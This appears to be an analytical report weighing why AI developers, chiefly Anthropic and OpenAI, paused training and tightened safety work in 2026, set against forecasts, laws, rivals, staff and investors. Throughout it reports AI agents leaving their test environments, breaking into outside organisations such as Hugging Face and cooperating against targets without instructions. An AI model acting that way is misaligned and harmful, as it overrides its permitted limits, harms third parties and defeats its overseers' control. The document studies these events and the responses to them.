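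A revised forecast might explain why Anthropic acted in the autumn and not in June. Amodei dates the acceleration to the summer, so he would have had new information after the June warning. METR published an estimate in November that perhaps 80% of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI doing AI research, but Anthropic had already disclosed the delay by then, so the publication cannot have caused it. A dated internal estimate from before the decision would be much better evidence that a revised forecast led to the delay.

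In September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick also said his company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, but Google went on to release four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. Two developers can evidently see similar signs of acceleration and make different decisions, perhaps because one thinks its safeguards are stronger or has more to lose by waiting.

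### An incident that made a forecast credible

Managers may also have known about the forecast for months and taken it seriously only after the attack. Anthropic's actions fit this sequence fairly well. It published a warning in June without pausing, learned of the attack in July, called for the industry to slow down in September and had delayed its own pretraining by late October.

Amodei's argument in September has the same structure. He started from what the agents had already done and estimated what more capable ones might do in 6 to 12 months. The attack showed that agents could cooperate against outside targets without instructions, which improving test scores would not have shown. Although the attack did little damage, his forecast gave a reason to expect a disaster. Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as they learned the details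 of the attack.

A general fear of more capable AI explains the breadth of Anthropic's measures better than the break-ins do. A company that was only fixing the fault behind an incident would have concentrated on test environments and internet access. Anthropic also worked on preventing the theft of model weights, on alignment and on how quickly a new model could help with research. Mathur reports that Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and began replacing outside software with its own.

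But the explanation is hard to disprove, because forecasts of rapid progress appeared throughout 2026 and any action after July therefore follows both a forecast and an incident. It still can't account for the April transfers, which came too early. Amodei says progress accelerated in the same summer as the attack, so managers might have slowed down by the autumn even if the agents had stayed inside their test environment.

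A reaction to incidents, and in Astra's case to the Critical rating, is enough to explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses and their focus on controlling agents. For Anthropic's pretraining delay, the combined explanation fits the dates best, with anticipation alone close behind. Evidence from inside the company could reverse that order. If the board discussed a delay in June, the attack would matter much less. If the delay first appeared in the minutes in August, with the attack given as the reason, the case for anticipation would be weak.

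### Companies with and without an incident

If incidents caused the pauses, companies that had an incident should have changed more than those that did not. By the end of September, four of the five best-known American developers had disclosed that their models had broken into another organisation.

| Company | Disclosed incidents | Known restraint, July to November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face in July, then others | Paused training in August and September, limited Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
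| Anthropic | Break-ins during tests, disclosed from 30 July | Halted some tests and training, delayed pretraining and paused general releases |
| Meta | One break-in, disclosed 5 August | Delayed a Muse model |
| Google | Three break-ins in May, disclosed 18 September | Limited early access to Gemini 4 Argon, with no known training pause |
| SpaceXAI | None known | None known |

Meta's delay to its Muse AI launch is known from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who cited it while arguing that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access, but the restriction alone does not show that safety was the reason, because companies also restrict early access when they are short of chips. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed with Amodei's call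 for a slowdown, Tom's Hardware reports, but he is not known to have paused any training or moved any staff.

The table gives at best weak support to the reactive explanation. The only company without a known incident also has no known restraint, but with one such company among five, a permutation test could not give a p-value below 1/5. Google had three break-ins and no known training pause, so an incident does not reliably lead to a pause.

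The attack on Hugging Face was also a shock common to all developers, who learned of it in the same week. Amodei, who abbreviates the incident as OAI-HF, argued that each developer should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them". If the other companies responded half as much as OpenAI, comparing them with OpenAI would show only half of OpenAI's response.

The incidents at different companies were not independent either. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins nine days after OpenAI announced its own, and found them by searching old test runs. If OpenAI's announcement prompted that search, a reaction to one incident uncovered others. Google disclosed its May break-ins only after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired. The table would show a company as having no incident if it had not searched and no journalist had questioned it. SpaceXAI might have had no incidents, or it might not have looked for them.

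## Do rivals, laws, staff or investors explain the changes better?

AI developers faced other pressures in 2026 besides forecasts and incidents. Rivals kept releasing stronger models, new laws took effect, well-known researchers resigned and Anthropic sold shares to the public. Any of these could have led a company to change its safety work on the dates in the record.

Some of these pressures may also be steps between an incident and a company's response. Suppose an incident leads a company to raise its safety share by 0.5 points straight away, and also prompts a law that makes it add another 1.5 points. The incident caused the whole 2-point rise, but a regression that controls for the law would attribute only 0.5 points to the incident. Researchers should therefore control for laws that would have passed anyway, but not for laws that the incident brought about. The same goes for resignations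 and bad publicity.

Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, provoke a public backlash and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

### Rivals

Competition can push safety spending down, as the race models predict. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The company also told investors that new models drive use of its products and that staying at the frontier requires continuous model releases (Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

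Amodei thinks competition can also push safety up, in what he calls a "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei concedes that competition also drives a race to the bottom. He says the leading company has the most influence over the others, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. His claim is hard to check because he calls the practice only "X" and names no company that copied it.

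The public record offers some support for the influence of rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. But the UK government had also asked developers for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. Sam Altman responded to a rival faster on 12 September 2026, when he matched Amodei's pledge on outside evaluators the same day, though only with a pledge of his own. His response was too quick for recruits or customers to have influenced him, so he was more likely concerned about OpenAI's reputation.

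Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, gave an account that supports both views. He had joined earlier in the year because of the company's reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

Competition may better explain when a company can hold back than why it wants to. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by withholding Mythos. Anthropic then had a weak third quarter compared with OpenAI, but Mowshowitz thought it clearly had the best model again after it released Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic disclosed the training delay a month later. It was probably ahead at the time of both delays, which fits the race experiment in which participants who were behind took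 more risks.

A rival's price cut is a better test of competitive pressure than its release of a new model, because a new model also shows what AI can now do. If a developer shortened a planned delay after a competitor halved its prices, and there had been no new forecast or incident, competition would be the likely cause. Records of rejected job offers would help test for a race to the top. If there is one, a practice should spread first to the companies that lose recruits for lacking it.

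Imitation can also spread the effect of an incident from one company to another. If OpenAI tightens its tests after a break-in and Google copies the new tests to keep up, Google is responding indirectly to the break-in.

### Laws and the White House accord

Companies usually have to prepare for a law before it takes effect, so they spend in anticipation of the law rather than of a capability. Their managers have reason to spend if they expect a regulator to check, even if they don't believe that AI will become dangerous.

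| Law | Adopted | When duties on frontier developers begin |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force from August 2024 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

These laws require developers of the most advanced models to document how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. None sets a minimum safety budget. If a developer hired 20 people in autumn 2026 to handle incident reports, New York's deadline would explain the hiring better than any forecast of AI progress. Reporting duties, like extra testing, can reveal more incidents, which complicates any incident count across 2026.

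The threat of EU fines probably doesn't explain why OpenAI restricted its work on Astra, although the EU had gained the power to fine frontier developers five days earlier, on 2 August. Companies had known that date for two years, so one worried about fines would have prepared before it. Google and Meta faced the same date, and neither is known to have paused any training that month. OpenAI also concentrated on controlling its own agents, which fits the attack on Hugging Face better than it fits a general legal duty.

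That attack may have helped some newer laws pass. In the second week of September, OpenAI dropped its opposition to four California bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them the next day, creating the first state framework for independent AI audits. AI Central, a commentary site, traces that week's bills, pledges and resignations to the Hugging Face attack. For the bills, that explanation is probably too simple, since California legislators usually work on a bill for months before the governor signs it. The attack may still have helped them pass or won OpenAI's support. It cannot have influenced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because both became law before it.

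The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking into systems unintentionally;
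- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls.

The accord is not legally enforceable, though governments could later write its measures into law. It does not appoint a common auditor or require a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both comply while doing very different amounts of work.

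The accord's clause on unintended hacking closely matches the summer's break-ins, which suggests that the accord was partly a response to them. But it cannot have caused Anthropic's pledge on evaluators, which came 17 days earlier, or OpenAI's widest pause, which was public by 25 September. Its effect would be easier to see at Meta or SpaceXAI, which are not known to have made a similar pledge beforehand. If either appointed an outside auditor and a board committee that autumn, the accord would be a likely reason.

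On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report is due in early February 2027. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that investors also worried that a Democratic-led Congress would crack down on AI in 2027. A company that expected a crackdown might tighten its safeguards early, to prepare for strict rules or to persuade legislators that they were unnecessary.

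A company may expect a different law from the one it asks for in public. In October, *Politico* reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Critics said the draft would also override parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would change that part. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed much broader powers to block models. A company would probably budget less to prepare for the draft bill than for his November proposal.

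Legal deadlines should lead to spending on audits, reports and compliance staff at every company the law covers, whatever its recent record of incidents. A postponed deadline would be an especially good test of whether the law caused the spending. If legislators moved a date back by a year for unrelated reasons, a developer that then put off its hiring was preparing for the law, while one that hired on schedule had another reason.

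### Staff

Frontier developers depend on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, so managers may improve safety to keep them. But resignations can also directly reduce safety investment if the people who leave worked on safety.

Coxon, who worked on pretraining and had been at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September because he feared that AI companies were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes how his colleagues at Anthropic reacted. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist, put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade above 10%. Drake Thomas, who works on safety, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival.

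Public positions changed within days of Coxon's resignation. By 10 September Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, and two days later Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier. But Pachocki had called for a slowdown two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI had paused training in August, and Anthropic had started moving engineers in April. Coxon may have hastened the September statements, but he cannot have started the changes.

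Like the attack on Hugging Face, his resignation may have given more force to Anthropic's June warning about self-improving AI. After he left, it was clearer that ignoring the warning could lead other researchers to leave too. In that case, staff pressure and the forecast would be parts of the same explanation.

David Robinson focused on more practical matters when he resigned from OpenAI. He was among the company's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years, and had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. In an essay quoted by thezvi, he wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the colleagues he had met there had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to hire people with that experience and to build in the redundancy and slow planning common in those industries. He also wants new science, developed before anyone builds more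 capable models, to ensure that those models behave safely when nobody is watching.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". OpenAI is not known to have changed its hiring or safety budget in response. It dismissed three safety researchers in the same week, which would lower its safety headcount unless it replaced them.

Robinson's advice is specific enough that its influence could be visible in OpenAI's job advertisements. After a break-in, a company would naturally look for engineers who can secure its test environments. If OpenAI began advertising for people who had worked in aviation or nuclear safety, his criticism would be a more likely influence, although the same incidents might have made managers more willing to listen to him. Records of exit interviews and rejected job offers would show how often safety came up, including among people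 who left without a public statement.

### Investors and reputation

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November. That sale and a private one to companies such as Google and Nvidia raised about $107 billion in total. The new shareholders cannot outvote the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But investors can influence the company through the share price. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September. A low share price will make it expensive to sell more shares if it needs to. A fall would also reduce the value of its employees' shares.

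In June, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that a listing could show whether investors value safety or see it as a handicap. The first apparent test came on 30 November, when Amodei announced the training delay and the shares rose 15.9%.

| Date | Share price | News |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 at the close | First day of trading |
| 25 November | $73.85 at the lowest | Fall after the listing |
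| 27 November | $91.88 at the close | Recovery under way |
| 30 November | $106.45 at the close | Amodei's essay, and entry into the MSCI indexes |
| 3 December | $121.04 at the close | Nasdaq announces entry into the Nasdaq 100 |

The rise is weak evidence about the delay. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever their managers thought of Amodei's essay. The bank Berenberg estimated that index funds could buy more than $19 billion of the shares in the first month, counting all the main indexes (Wang, 2026, *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*).

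Index buying may not explain the whole rise either. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* shows that MSCI had announced the change by 20 November, so traders had time to buy beforehand. SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Anthropic's shares had already gained 24% from their low before the essay appeared. A wider recovery in AI stocks was another influence, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026).

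Investors could already read about the delay in the prospectus from 26 October, before they bought any shares. The essay added the January date, the pause in general releases and the latest staff transfers.

The size of the rise is another reason to doubt that the value investors placed on the delay explains most of it. At the offer price, Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a gain of $14.57 a share added roughly $190 billion. The company's revenue over six weeks, at its third-quarter rate, is about $8 billion.

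Minute-by-minute prices would be more informative. Index funds do much of their buying at the end of the day, so a jump within minutes of the essay's publication would point to Amodei, and one in the last minutes of trading would point to MSCI. Comparing Anthropic with similar AI stocks would remove the effect of the wider recovery.

Some critics think developers announce safety measures for political or commercial gain. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the largest developers are using safety to keep out smaller competitors and to please investors before their listings and the November elections. AI Central makes a similar point about regulation, arguing that a large company can afford lawyers and auditors, while a developer that gives its model away may have no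 central organisation in which to embed an evaluator.

Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed to its recent training pause, and its spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". OpenAI's reply is a more direct answer to the charge, because pausing training can cost a company money and calling for regulation doesn't have to. Neither reply rules out a commercial motive, since a company can believe its warnings and also benefit from them.

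Tech Trenches bases its suspicion on timing. Amodei's September essay came ten days before a model launch, and his November essay came eleven days after the listing. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic had so many important dates that autumn. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, 69 were within eleven days of the launches on 22 September and 9 November, the publication of the prospectus or the listing. A date picked at random from that period would therefore have looked suspicious 86% of the time. Tech Trenches says it cannot prove that anyone timed the announcements.

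It is harder to explain work as publicity when a company keeps quiet about it. Anthropic seems not to have announced its April staff transfers until the end of August, and it first disclosed the training delay as a risk, which was more likely to deter investors than attract them. Neither fact rules out other commercial reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a service reliable for customers.

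Of these pressures, concern for reputation is also the most likely way for an incident to lead to changes, because it depends on outsiders finding out. Google's break-ins offer a way to check this, because the public learned of them four months late. If Google's records show that it tightened its testing soon after discovering the break-ins, it reacted to the incidents themselves, but if it changed nothing until September, it was probably reacting to the publicity.
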